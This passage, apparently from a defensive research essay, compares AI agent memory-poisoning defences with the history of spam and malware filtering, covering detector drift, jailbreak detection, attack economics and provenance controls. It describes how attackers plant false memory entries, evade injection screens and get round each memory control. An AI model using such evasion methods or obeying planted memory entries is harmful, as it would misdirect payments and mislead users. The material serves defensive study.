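
AUT = [(F₁ + F₂)/2 + (F₂ + F₃)/2 + … + (Fₙ₋₁ + Fₙ)/2] / (n − 1)

Here Fₖ is the F1 score in month k and n is the number of months. AUT is roughly the average F1 score over the period, and a perfect classifier would score 1.

| Test | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled data (F1) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
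| First year after training (AUT) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Second year | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Third year | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Fourth year | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| All four years | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Most of the early decay came from missed malware rather than false alarms. Over the first two years, Drebin's precision averaged 0.85 but its detection rate averaged only 0.49, so an operator who tracked only precision would have noticed little wrong.

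Other kinds of malware drifted less. A classifier for Windows programs had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, and one for PDF files had 0.97 over ten weeks. Kan and colleagues suggest that malicious PDFs are easier to recognise because many of them rely on embedded JavaScript, though ten weeks may also be too short to show much drift. If the first explanation is right, detection lasts longer when an attack needs a component that the attacker can't drop. A strong-signal attack on memory needs its command, but a weak-signal attack has no such component.

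### The price of fresh labels

Kan and colleagues then retrained both classifiers every month, labelling either all the new apps or only the ones whose classification was most uncertain.

| Apps labelled each month | Labels over four years | Drebin (AUT) | DeepDrebin (AUT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Most uncertain 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Most uncertain 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
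| Most uncertain 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labelling 1% of the apps produced nearly half the improvement that labelling all of them did. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labelling all four years of apps would take almost seven years of daily work.

Quarantining apps instead of retraining raised AUT only to 0.54 for Drebin and 0.61 for DeepDrebin, and left about 29,000 and 35,000 apps, respectively, for someone to check.

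Detectors trained on newer data don't necessarily stay accurate longer. *DRIFT* (2026) tested detectors of the domain names that malware generates to contact its operators. Models trained on 2023 data started with low error rates but deteriorated rapidly within one or two years. Retraining on ordinary new samples does little against deliberate evasion. In *REPLICANT* (2026), it recovered much of the accuracy that malware detectors had lost to drift, but it lowered the success rate of evasion attacks only from 93.9% to 88.5%.

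### Ten months of jailbreaks

The best time-ordered evidence on attacks against language models concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) uses about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts from February to December 2023. To simulate daily use, it draws 3,000 of the jailbreaks from a set of 76 prompts, sampled according to their popularity on a website.

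A detector based on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained on the first month of data, had a miss rate that rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary prompts, the detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks without retraining and 99.7% with weekly retraining.

When it started with a month of correct labels, the detector did equally well whether it was retrained on correct labels or on its own verdicts. Retraining on its own verdicts would be very useful for memory screening, where labels are scarce, but it did less well when the detector started with only one week of correct labels. In that case, with 0.3% false positives allowed, weekly retraining on its own verdicts caught 97.3%, compared with 99.8% for correct labels. Monthly retraining on its own verdicts caught 95.6%, about the same as never retraining.

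Retraining a detector on its own labels can improve it only against attacks that it already mostly catches. Piet and colleagues tested two automated attacks that were absent from the data, and counted only prompts that had drawn a harmful response. The retrained detector caught 10% of one and 14% of the other. A separate monitor extracted the suspected jailbreak, combined it with other harmful requests and checked whether a model answered them. It caught 51% and 79%, respectively.

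Memory screening has no equally simple test of what an entry does, because a genuine refund policy and a false one change the agent's behaviour in the same way. The good results from self-labelling may not transfer to memory screening, because jailbreaks made up about 17% of the data and the researchers assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector. A memory screen would also mislabel most weak-signal attacks.

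### Injection detectors on unfamiliar attacks

Several tests from 2026 measured how well injection detectors perform on attacks from a new source. These tests measure one of the main causes of decay, though they don't track attacks over time.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes of a language model's internal activity on 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary text. When training and test prompts were shuffled together from the same datasets, the probe for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ranked a random attack above a random benign prompt 99.6% of the time. When Fomin left a whole dataset out of training and tested on it, the figure averaged 91.2%. Part of the gap may come from the probe recognising which dataset a prompt came from, which a classifier could do 96.6% of the time. Many datasets contained only attacks or only benign text, so the source often revealed whether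 a prompt was an attack.

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set the thresholds of three released detectors to flag 1% of benign prompts in one dataset, then kept those thresholds for other kinds of attack. Miss rates ranged from 1% for one detector on jailbreaks to 97% for another on instructions hidden in documents. The detectors gave the attacks they missed an average attack probability of 1% or less. Every miss had to have a low score because the thresholds were below 3%, but holding only entries with middling scores for review would still not have caught these attacks.

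Biswas also prompted a 7-billion-parameter language model to judge the same texts. It missed 31% of the original attacks and 80.5% of the instructions hidden in documents, but it still ranked a hidden instruction above a benign document 91% of the time. Its false positive rate had fallen from 1% to 0.1%, so the old threshold was too strict for the new material. A developer could recover some detection, without retraining or examples of the new attack, by lowering the threshold until the model again flagged 1% of benign documents.

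Some detectors worked well on unfamiliar attacks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an average detection rate of 99.98% on types of attack left out of training, with no false positives. *PP3D* (2025) reports 97.8% detection, at 1% false positives, on scam web pages collected well after training. The attacks in each study share a purpose that is hard to hide, which is extracting a system prompt in the first and manipulating a visitor with a deceptive page in the second.

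A developer may not notice when a screen stops working. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, notes that a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until someone supplies correct labels. Leong tested a monitor that compares the latest 100 scores with earlier ones. It detected 86.8% of the changes, after about 40 inputs on average, but the changes mostly replaced benign prompts with harmful ones. If 1 in 10,000 memory writes were poisoned, only about 1 in 100 windows of 100 writes would contain any poison, and the overall distribution of scores would hardly change. Without recalibration, the monitor's false alarms also rose 5.4-fold on mixed production traffic.

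### Average detection when both sides keep changing

The protection lost depends on how quickly the defender recovers. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated retraining system at the security vendor Sangfor. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor needed to add 15 new kinds of threat to its screening model. The system added 14 of them by generating training examples and retraining the model. Each update took 16–24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40–90 hours by hand. The system failed on an attack in a language for which it could not generate good examples.

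A simple model can turn recovery time into average detection. Suppose detection is h when the screen is current and falls to l when attackers change their methods. Attackers change every T days, and the defender recovers after L days. Detection is then l for L days out of every T and h for the rest, so

average detection = h − (h − l) × L / T

This holds as long as L is no greater than T. The table uses illustrative values of 90% for h and 30% for l.

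| Attackers change every | Defender recovers after | Average detection |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 day | 88% |
| 30 days | 4 days | 82% |
| 30 days | 10 days | 70% |
| 30 days | 21 days | 48% |
| 15 days | 10 days | 50% |
| 10 days | 10 days | 30% |

L starts when the attack changes, but Sangfor's times leave out the period before its staff learned of a threat. Cutting retraining from four days to one raises average detection by 6 points, while failing to notice an attack for 20 days lowers it by 40. Sangfor's process also needed at least 30 examples of each threat, and someone poisoning one company's agent may supply only one.

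Attackers who can test the screen can adapt more often than once a month. If they find a new method five days after each recovery, and recovery takes ten days, T falls to 15 days and average detection to 50%. The model underestimates detection if many attackers never adapt, as was true of spammers. If only half of the attacks changed in the original 30-day example, average detection would be 80% instead of 70%. The model also assumes that retraining fully restores detection, as it roughly did for Lowd and Meek's filters.

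### Poison that stays in the store

A spam message that gets through usually does its damage soon or not at all. A poisoned entry can stay in memory until something removes it. Once the numbers settle,

poisoned entries in the store = attempts per day × miss rate × days an entry survives

If attackers make ten attempts a day, the screen misses 30% of them, and poisoned entries survive for 90 days, the store holds 270 poisoned entries. These numbers are also illustrative, and an attempt here is an entry that the agent would store if the screen allowed it.

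Most of those entries arrive while the screen is out of date. In the 30-day example, the screen misses 70% of attempts for ten days and admits 70 entries, then misses 10% for twenty days and admits 20 more. Retraining blocks most later attempts but doesn't remove the 70 entries already in the store.

The developer can remove many of the poisoned entries by rescanning the store after each update to the screen. Microsoft's zero-hour auto purge does something similar for email, removing delivered messages from inboxes if its filters later identify them as malicious. Suppose the updated screen would have missed 10 of the 100 attempts made during those ten days, all of them among the 70 that got in. Rescanning would then remove the other 60. The store would hold 90 poisoned entries after each rescan and up to 150 just before the next one, with an average of 100 instead of 270.

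Rescanning also repeats the base-rate problem on a larger scale. If 1 in 10,000 writes is a poisoning attempt, ten attempts a day implies 100,000 writes a day, or about 9 million stored entries after 90 days. If the new version wrongly rejected 0.1% of the legitimate entries that the old one had accepted, each rescan would flag about 9,000 legitimate entries to find 60 poisoned ones. A developer should therefore quarantine flagged entries rather than delete them, and might start with those that can affect payments or permissions.

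A rescan can't undo harm already done, such as a payment or email the agent has sent, and it may miss new entries that the agent wrote after acting on a poisoned one. Rescanning helps most when entries are stored long before they are used. In the example, the 60 removed entries stay in the store for an average of five days instead of 90, so an instruction triggered by a question about backups may never take effect.

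### Do larger models decay more slowly?

Among small detectors, larger ones seem to do better, but the evidence doesn't show a steady benefit from size beyond that range. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, the smaller of two fixed detectors, with about a third as many parameters as the larger, caught 93.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, while the larger caught 98.0%. Weekly retraining on correct labels almost closed the gap, raising the rates to 99.7% and 99.8%. Biswas found that a 22-million-parameter detector missed far more attacks of every kind tested than an 86-million-parameter model from the same family.

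In Fomin's tests on unseen datasets, ranking accuracy rose from 82.9% for a model with 2 billion parameters to 91.2% for one with 8 billion. It then levelled off, at 92.0% for the 27-billion model and 91.0% for the 70-billion model. These models came from different families, so size wasn't the only difference. Kan and colleagues' neural network did better than the linear model in the second year but had no advantage over the four years as a whole.

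Ming and colleagues provide the clearest case where training mattered more than size. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 22 out of 100 (F1) on a new category of false claims about territory, and 99 after retraining. Three versions of a rival model, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, scored 27, 14 and 21. The rivals hadn't been trained for that category, so the comparison isn't fair, but extra size didn't make up for the missing examples. None of these tests used a frontier model, so detection might decay more slowly in the strongest screens, though the results give no reason to assume that.

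### What retraining cannot restore

The false claims about territory looked like ordinary text, but retraining worked because the same kinds of claim recur and Sangfor's staff could label them. With false refund policies, however, learning that one shop never raised its refund limit to £500 doesn't help a screening model judge whether the next shop's announcement is true.

*DriftNet* (2026), which detects injections from the record of an agent's steps, missed 12 attacks in its test. In nine of them, the step labelled as the injection looked like routine tool output and contained no readable instruction for any detector to find. Errors in the generated test data probably explain some of these nine cases.

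In the model of average detection, these attacks lower h itself, so recovering faster helps little. Retrained and adapted detectors caught only 42–47% of weak-signal attacks in MPBench. If a screen caught 45% of ten such attempts a day and each missed entry survived for 90 days, the store would hold about 495 poisoned entries, even with nightly retraining. Rescanning would remove few of them if the screen again checked only the text. A rescan that compared entries with the company's current refund rules could find a false policy that more retraining would not reveal.

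## What attacks cost, what they earn and what defence costs

Retraining and rescanning reduce the number of poisoned entries in an agent's memory, but attackers will keep trying as long as successful attacks earn enough to cover the cost of failed ones. Nobody has measured what memory poisoning costs and earns, but researchers have measured this for spam, in one case by getting inside a spammer's network.

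### One sale in 12.5 million emails

In 2008 the press widely quoted an IBM employee's claim that spam from the Storm botnet was earning "millions and millions of dollars every day". In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) found a way to check the claim. Storm's operators sent orders from a few master servers through infected computers that acted as relays to other infected computers, which sent the spam. The researchers let Storm infect eight of their own machines and use them as relays. As orders passed through these machines, the researchers changed the links in some of the messages to point to harmless copies of the spammers' websites, then counted the visitors.

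Over 26 days, about 350 million of these emails advertised an online pharmacy. The site received visits from about 10,500 internet addresses, excluding automated crawlers, and 28 visitors reached the purchase page. Kanich and colleagues counted these as sales totalling $2,731.88. Some of the 28 might have abandoned a real order, so the true sales total could be lower.

The eight relays handled roughly 1.5% of Storm's network. Scaled up to the whole network, the pharmacy spam brought in about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was active. At the higher rate it would earn about $3.5 million a year, and the pharmacy's operators probably kept half of that.

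That was a decent income, but each million emails earned less than $8, while hiring someone to send them cost up to $80. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's owners were advertising the pharmacy themselves, because nobody paying the market price could have made a profit. If so, they wrote, spammers' margins might be thin enough for new defences to hurt them. They stressed that this was a single data point.

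An attack that earns very little can still do a lot of harm. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) draws on infiltration research to estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. Spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times as much. The true ratio must be higher, because this one compares American costs with worldwide revenue.

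### Three banks

In *Click Trajectories*, published three years after the Storm study, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the business that spammers would find hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the websites automatically and grouped pages that looked alike. Most of the shops belonged to affiliate programmes, which supplied the website, took the payments and delivered the goods. The spammers only advertised, typically for a commission of 30–50%.

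The researchers then placed more than 100 orders for drugs, herbal products, replica watches and software. They got payment details for 76 orders, which went through only 13 banks. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods that the spam advertised. This figure assumes that all the shops in a programme used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the repeat purchases.

| What the seller needed | What a replacement took |
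|---|---|
| A domain name | Under $1 when bought in bulk, from any of about 900 registrars |
| Web hosting | From about $30 a month, or $5–200 per thousand hijacked computers |
| An account for card payments | Days or weeks of checks, and a deposit the payment company could keep |

Levchenko and colleagues continued to place orders for four months. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but only one new bank appeared.

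### Why losing an account hurt more than losing messages

Stefan Savage, who worked on both studies, had been reading a history of the drug war and its failed attempts to cut supply. In USENIX's *Interview with Stefan Savage*, he says the history helped the group see that technical defences had played at best a minor role against attackers who were after money.

Blocking an email stops only that email. Kanich and colleagues describe how filters led spammers to vary their messages and send more of them. Closing a seller's payment account stops every sale that depends on it, including sales from messages that had already got past the filters. The seller also loses income while looking for another bank, and may lose a deposit that could exceed $1 million.

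Savage (2013) explains how brand owners used this weakness. An investigator bought something from a counterfeit shop and identified the bank from the card transaction. The brand owner complained to Visa or Mastercard, which passed the complaint to the bank. The bank was liable under its contract with the card network, so it had good reason to close the account. Savage said this worked "amazingly well". An affiliate manager quoted by Krebs on Security said that from November 2011 Visa imposed fines of $25,000 for every domain that used brand names such as Viagra, and that some banks then refused to deal with pharmacies at all.

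Most sellers kept selling after losing a payment account. Researchers followed 48 accounts that disappeared after a complaint. The seller's next sale went through a different bank in 69% of cases and the same bank in 10%, and in the other 21% no later purchase succeeded. That share was similar, at 18%, among 185 accounts that disappeared without a complaint. The main harm to sellers was having to change banks. Complaints did more harm when a brand owner kept making them. In late 2011 one software company pursued every account it could find among sellers of counterfeit software, then the accounts that replaced them, and several programmes shut down.

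Two of the software sellers kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products, since only a brand's owner could complain about sales of that brand. Pharmacies began listing drugs by their generic names, and more of them disguised the type of business in their card transactions. Some telephoned new customers or asked for photo ID to keep investigators out. According to McCoy (2016), payment companies working for counterfeiters had by then built systems to filter out test purchases and were sharing blacklists of suspected investigators.

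These sellers now had false positives too, because most of the people they screened were real customers. After one pharmacy programme began requiring photo ID, an affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were going through.

### The break-even detection rate

A simple formula shows how good a screen has to be before an attack stops paying. Let c be the cost of one attempt, A the cost of adapting the attack to the screen, and N the number of attempts the attacker makes with the adapted version. Let r be the chance that an unblocked attempt takes effect, and v what it is worth to the attacker when it does. If the screen detects a share d of attempts, the average profit per attempt is

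(1 − d) × r × v − c − A / N

The attacker breaks even when this is zero, which gives

break-even detection rate = 1 − (c + A / N) / (r × v)

If the screen's detection rate against the adapted attack is higher than this, the attack loses money on average. If the formula gives a negative number, the attack loses money even without a screen.

Here are two invented cases with the same costs.

| | Bulk campaign | Targeted attack |
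|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt (c) | $0.001 | $0.001 |
| Cost of adapting (A) | $500 | $500 |
| Attempts (N) | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Chance an unblocked attempt takes effect (r) | 5% | 40% |
| Value when it does (v) | $0.10 | $10,000 |
| Full cost per attempt (c + A / N) | $0.0015 | $50.001 |
| Average income per unblocked attempt (r × v) | $0.005 | $4,000 |
| Break-even detection rate | 70% | 98.75% |

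PromptArmor caught 84.44% of strong-signal attacks in MPBench. At that rate the bulk campaign would lose about $720, while the targeted attacker would make about $5,700. PromptArmor caught only 42.50% of weak-signal attacks, and at that rate the bulk campaign would make about $1,400.

A screen that detected 90% of both kinds of attack would end the bulk campaign but leave the targeted attacker an average profit of $3,500. The attacks that remain should therefore be fewer, more carefully prepared and more harmful. The history of spam partly fits this prediction. Rao and Reiley describe how a specialised industry replaced independent spammers who ran their own shops, although filtering was not the only pressure on them. Driving away bulk attackers also reduces the screen's precision, because it lowers the base rate of attacks.

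At 98.75% detection, the targeted attacker breaks even only on average, with about a 5% chance that any of the ten attempts works and a $500 loss if none does. Someone with little money or a fear of prison might give up well before that point, while a spy or saboteur might carry on well past it. The history of spam also shows that some attackers keep using methods that filters have caught for years.

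The formula also shows why closing accounts was so effective. Filtering raises d, while disrupting payments lowers v for every message. Halving v in the bulk campaign would lower the break-even rate from 70% to 40%, and even PromptArmor's weak-signal detection rate would then make the campaign unprofitable.

### Putting memory attacks into the formula

r depends heavily on the agent. In MPBench, a planted false fact worked from start to finish about 27% of the time on HERMES and 0.5% of the time on OpenClaw. At those success rates, the bulk campaign would have a break-even detection rate of about 94% on HERMES and would lose money on OpenClaw even without a screen. MPBench measured whether an entry influenced a later session, not whether anyone profited, but the comparison suggests that a stricter policy on what the agent saves could deter bulk attacks more cheaply than a better detector.

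One memory write can also influence many sessions. A recipient reads a spam email at most once, but an agent may retrieve a planted recommendation whenever its user asks about a type of product. If each successful write in the bulk campaign influenced ten sessions worth $0.10 each, v would be $1 and the break-even rate would rise from 70% to 97%. A redirected payment probably repeats less often, because an unpaid supplier will complain.

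Ready-made tools lower A, the cost of adapting. Private scanning services did this for malware authors, who shared the cost of testing by paying a fee. In LLMail-Inject, the teams that beat the language-model judge needed 506 attempts on average. If a program could write and test each variant for a cent, 506 attempts would cost about $5, compared with $500 in the example. With A at zero, the break-even rate for the bulk campaign would be 80%. The targeted attacker would gain little, because adapting already cost little compared with $10,000.

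Shared screens increase N, which can make small companies worth attacking. Suppose a successful attack on a small company is worth $100, with the other figures as in the targeted case. Ten attempts would cost about $50 each and earn $40 each, so the attack would lose money even if the company had no screen. But if 1,000 such companies use the same screen, one bypass may work against all of them. The cost per attempt would then drop to about five cents, and the attack would be profitable until detection reached almost 99.9%.

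A shared screen has an advantage too, because its provider can learn about a bypass from one customer and fix it for all of them. If the provider stopped the bulk campaign after 100,000 attempts instead of a million, the cost per attempt would rise to $0.006, which is more than the $0.005 an unblocked attempt earns. The campaign would then lose money even if the screen had blocked none of those attempts. A fast fix is less useful against an attacker who makes ten attempts on one company, because all ten may be over before anyone notices.

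### Who plants memories for money

The best evidence from 2026 on commercial memory planting is Microsoft's count of prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Free tools supply the buttons, so A is close to zero, and publishing a button on a website costs almost nothing per visitor. The formula predicts that companies will keep planting preferences even if each one is worth only a few cents, unless the detection rate is very high or something else makes planting expensive.

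These companies are more exposed than Storm's operators were, because a prompt meant to make an assistant trust a company has to identify that company, which is usually a real business with customers and a reputation. An assistant provider could click the button from a test account, as investigators bought pills from counterfeit shops, and then warn the company or stop recommending it. Like the loss of a payment account, a penalty would hurt the company much more than one blocked write. But the provider would have to establish who planted the prompt, or a company could get a rival punished by planting prompts that praise the rival.

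Payment controls would probably work less well against a thief who redirects a payment meant for a supplier than they did against online pharmacies. A pharmacy needed an account that could take card payments from thousands of customers for months. The thief needs an account for only one transfer, and may have moved the money before the supplier asks about the unpaid invoice.

### The defender's budget

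Running a screen uses few extra tokens. In the study of benign traffic, Bhowmik measured the tokens each defence added as a share of the undefended agent's use. Checking each turn before storage added 1.5% and checking each retrieved memory added 3.0%, while the two defences that didn't call a model added nothing. All four together added 4.5%. The prompts were short and asked for a one-word answer, and AM-Sentry's strictest policy would use more tokens.

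Most of the cost of screening comes after the filter has classified a memory write. The following budget uses invented prices, PromptArmor's rates and a base rate of 1 in 10,000. It assumes that a company's agents make a million memory writes in three months.

| Cost | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 1,000 tokens per write at $0.20 per million tokens | $200 |
| Human review of every flag | 10,067 entries, two minutes each, at $40 an hour | $13,400 |
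| Or lost memories, if the screen blocks without review | 9,999 legitimate entries at $0.50 each | $5,000 |
| Updates | 14 updates, two hours of staff time each, at $40 an hour | $1,100 |

The number of updates and the hours are those Sangfor reported for its own retraining system. With human review, the total is about $14,700, or roughly $215 for each of the 68 poisoned entries caught. Blocking without review lowers the cost per entry caught to about $93, but that figure depends on a guess that each lost memory costs $0.50. The actual cost is lower for a note about a parking preference and could be far higher for one about an allergy.

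Screening costs $215 per attempt caught. That is well worth paying to stop the targeted attack, where an unblocked attempt earns the attacker $4,000 on average and presumably costs the victim at least as much. Rare bulk attacks don't justify the expense. Even if victims lost 100 times what the attacker gained, as with spam, an unblocked attempt in the bulk campaign would cost them only $0.50.

Bulk attacks are usually common, though. If they raised the base rate to 1 in 100, the screen would catch 6,767 poisoned entries and the cost per catch would fall to about $3.50. That is still more than $0.50, so human review would still be a poor use of money against bulk attacks. A provider could instead block repeated text automatically and spread the cost of updates over all its customers.

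Cost per catch also leaves out deterrence. A screen that drives attackers elsewhere has fewer attacks to catch, so its cost per catch rises. If a company dropped the screen for this reason, the attackers might come back.

### Do cheaper models favour attack or defence?

Models keep getting cheaper for the same level of performance, though how fast depends on the task. The examples below assume that costs fall 13-fold in a year.

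If all of an attacker's costs fell 13-fold, the break-even rate for the bulk campaign would rise from 70% to about 98%. If the cost of adapting fell that much but the cost of sending stayed the same, it would rise to 79%. For the targeted attack, a 13-fold fall in all costs would raise the rate only from 98.75% to 99.9%, because costs were never much of an obstacle.

Attacks between these two extremes may change the most. Suppose it costs $5 in model fees to research a small business and write a false policy that suits it, and an unblocked attempt has a 20% chance of earning $20. That is $4 on average, less than the attempt costs, so nobody would bother. A year later the same work would cost about 38 cents, and the attack would be profitable as long as detection stayed below about 90%, ignoring the cost of adapting. Spammers had to choose between sending the same text to millions of people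 and spending hours on one victim, but cheap models make it possible to tailor an attack to each of thousands of small businesses.

The defender's direct saving is much smaller. A 13-fold fall in price would cut the cost of the model calls in the budget from $200 to about $15, but human review would still cost $13,400. To save more, the defender has to replace some human review with model calls. Suppose a stronger model examined each flagged entry for 10 cents and passed only a tenth of them to a person. The second check would cost about $1,000 and human review about $1,300, and the cost of the second check would keep falling. This saving depends on the stronger model clearing legitimate entries without clearing poisoned ones.

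The assumed fall in price applies only to a fixed level of performance, so someone who always needs the best available model doesn't get the full reduction. Attackers who use weak signals will get most of the benefit, because writing a believable refund policy already takes no special ability. A defender may have to keep buying stronger models to deal with attackers who adapt.

Cheaper models therefore favour the attacker when a screen reads only the text of an entry. They lower the cost of writing plausible falsehoods, and more reasoning about the same words won't expose them. Defenders fare better when their screens can consult information that attackers can't buy or generate. If the same price bought 13 times the computation, the $200 in the budget would pay for 13,000 tokens per write. That may be enough to compare every new entry, not just the suspicious ones, with the company's supplier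 list and refund rules.

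## The controls other than content that contained spam and malware

Attackers can easily generate text but have more trouble controlling where a message, program or memory entry appears to come from. Email providers and software companies have long used origin as evidence alongside content filters. They have also limited what unfamiliar senders and programs can do.

### How the contests turned out

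Graham argued in 2002 that good enough filters would end spam, because spammers would stop sending messages that nobody read. In January 2004 Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, promised that within two years "spam will be solved", according to CBS News' *Gates*. A Microsoft spokesman quoted in Datamation's *Gates predicts death of spam* more cautiously expected spam to become "almost an afterthought".

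Spam made up about 60% of email when Gates spoke, according to Brightmail, a filtering company cited by Datamation. Microsoft later reported 97%, as Cluley noted in *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*. Kaspersky estimated 56% for 2017 (Bisson, 2018) and 45% for 2025. These companies see different mail and may count spam differently, so only Kaspersky's two figures are roughly comparable.

Most of this spam never reaches an inbox. *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (Google, 2025) reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of phishing and malware attempts. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) gives the same rate for spam, phishing and malware together, and reports that Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion emails a day. If the rate were exactly 99.9%, about 15 million unwanted messages would still get through every day. Google is reporting on its own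 product, and a provider can count only the missed messages that somebody later identifies.

SecurityWeek's *FBI* reports that the bureau received 1,008,597 complaints of online crime in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Many of these crimes didn't begin with an email, and the figures include only what victims reported. IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, attributes $3 billion to business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a manager or supplier to get a payment. These messages may contain no malware or sales pitch, only a plausible falsehood such as a new account number, so they are the closest email equivalent of a weak-signal attack on memory. Malicious or unwanted email attachments also increased in 2025, by 15% to more than 144 million, according to Kaspersky.

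Graham was right that filters could make email usable, but wrong that spammers would then give up. Gates was wrong about the date and about how people would pay for email, but providers eventually adopted the other part of his plan, sender verification.

### Verifying senders and limiting what they send

Email originally had no way to verify the sender, so anyone could put any address in the "From" line. Providers added two checks. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail, and the receiving provider checks the sending server against that list. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs each message, and the receiving provider verifies the signature with a key that the domain publishes. A later standard, DMARC, ties both checks to the address the recipient sees and lets the domain's owner ask receiving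 providers to reject mail that fails.

Passing these checks shows which domain sent a message, but the message can still be deceptive, because a spammer can register a domain and sign everything correctly. Authentication is useful mainly because it makes sender reputation reliable. A domain that sends spam damages its own reputation, and it can't use a bank's good reputation by forging the bank's address.

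Google began requiring some form of authentication in 2022, and Kumaran reported that unauthenticated mail to Gmail users then fell by 75%. In 2024 Google added rules for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. These senders have to authenticate their mail, let people unsubscribe with one click and keep spam complaints below a set rate. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* explains that Gmail slows down mail from senders that fail the checks. According to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65%. Valimail sells authentication services, but the figures are Google's. They measure compliance rather than spam, because a spammer who starts authenticating messages also reduces the count.

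Spammers responded to authentication by opening thousands of accounts with reputable free email services, according to Taylor and colleagues. The providers had tried to stop automated sign-ups with puzzles that only a person could solve, which Gates had also proposed, but spammers got people to solve them, some paid and others unaware of what they were helping with. Other spammers hijacked existing accounts or computers. *What happened to the promised spam solution* (2006) reported that botnets had made address and identity checks "almost irrelevant". Spammers still exploit reputable senders. Kaspersky found them using OpenAI's team invitations to send scams from genuine OpenAI addresses.

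Takedowns target the computers that control a botnet. The infected machines keep running but no longer receive commands. In November 2008, two network companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting firm whose servers controlled several large botnets. Spam worldwide fell by roughly two-thirds almost immediately, but it returned to about its earlier level by the following spring as the operators found new hosts. Closing the payment accounts of sellers who used spam had a more lasting effect on some of those sellers.

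### Why charging for each message failed

Gates also hoped to make senders pay. *Bill Gates' Spam Solution Prediction Rings Hollow* (Prince, 2009) describes a scheme in which recipients could charge strangers to email them. In another version, the sender's computer would instead have to solve a small puzzle for each message, which would hardly affect someone sending a few emails but would slow down a spammer sending millions.

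Suppose a computer must spend ten seconds solving a puzzle for each message it sends. It could then send 8,640 messages a day, and a botnet of 100,000 hijacked computers could send 864 million. Kanich and colleagues found that pharmacy spam from the Storm botnet produced one sale per 12.5 million emails, at about $98 per sale. At those rates, the botnet would still earn about $6,700 a day, and the owners of the hijacked computers would pay for the electricity. A legitimate newsletter with a million subscribers would need about 116 days on one computer to send each issue.

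Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton argued in 2004 that any puzzle hard enough to stop spammers would also stop many legitimate senders. The scheme also required nearly everyone to adopt it, because otherwise a provider that rejected mail without a solved puzzle would lose most of its users' legitimate mail.

A similar charge on memory writes would probably fail for the same reason. A targeted attacker may need only a few writes, while a busy agent makes thousands.

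### Signatures, permitted programs and sandboxes

Code signing does for software roughly what DKIM does for email. A developer signs a program with a private key, and a certificate authority vouches for the developer's identity. The operating system can then warn about unsigned programs or refuse to run them, and the authority can revoke a certificate after someone misuses it. But whoever steals the key can sign malware. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, included drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, the attackers altered the company's software before the company signed it, so they didn't need to steal a key. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update.

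A computer can block every program that isn't on a permitted list instead of looking for malware. Australia's signals intelligence agency estimated in 2011 that such a list, two kinds of software update and tighter control of administrator accounts would together have prevented at least 85% of the targeted intrusions it had dealt with the year before. The estimate doesn't separate the list's effect from that of the other three measures. Attackers got around such lists by using programs already on them, especially PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows.

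Phones run every app in a sandbox, so a malicious game normally can't read a banking app's files. The effect is hard to measure because a sandbox limits the damage from malware rather than the number of infections. Sandboxing fails if the malware exploits a flaw in the sandbox or the user approves its permission requests.

### The same controls for memory

Each of these controls has an approximate equivalent for agent memory.

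| Control on email or software | Equivalent for memory | How an attacker might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender authentication, code signing | Provenance labels that software assigns | Have the agent rewrite the text, or compromise a trusted source |
| Sender reputation | A trust score for each source | Behave well first, or hijack a trusted account |
| Sending limits | A cap on writes from one source | Write one entry, or use many sources |
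| Permitted programs | A list of sources that may write | Plant the text in a permitted source |
| Sandbox | A separate store for untrusted entries, which can't trigger actions | Get an entry copied into the main store |
| Revoked certificates, removal of delivered mail | Expiry and rollback | Act before the entry goes, or have the agent copy it |
| User permission | Approval of consequential entries | Make a false entry look routine |

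Trust scores show how a weakness in spam filtering can carry over to agent memory. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a memory system that records which agent wrote each entry, how the entry arrived and how trusted the writer was at the time. In one test, an agent behaved well and then began inserting false entries. Its trust score fell by 72%, but only in response to false entries it had already written. Such a score works against a writer who keeps inserting them, as a spammer keeps sending mail, but not against one who needs only a single entry.

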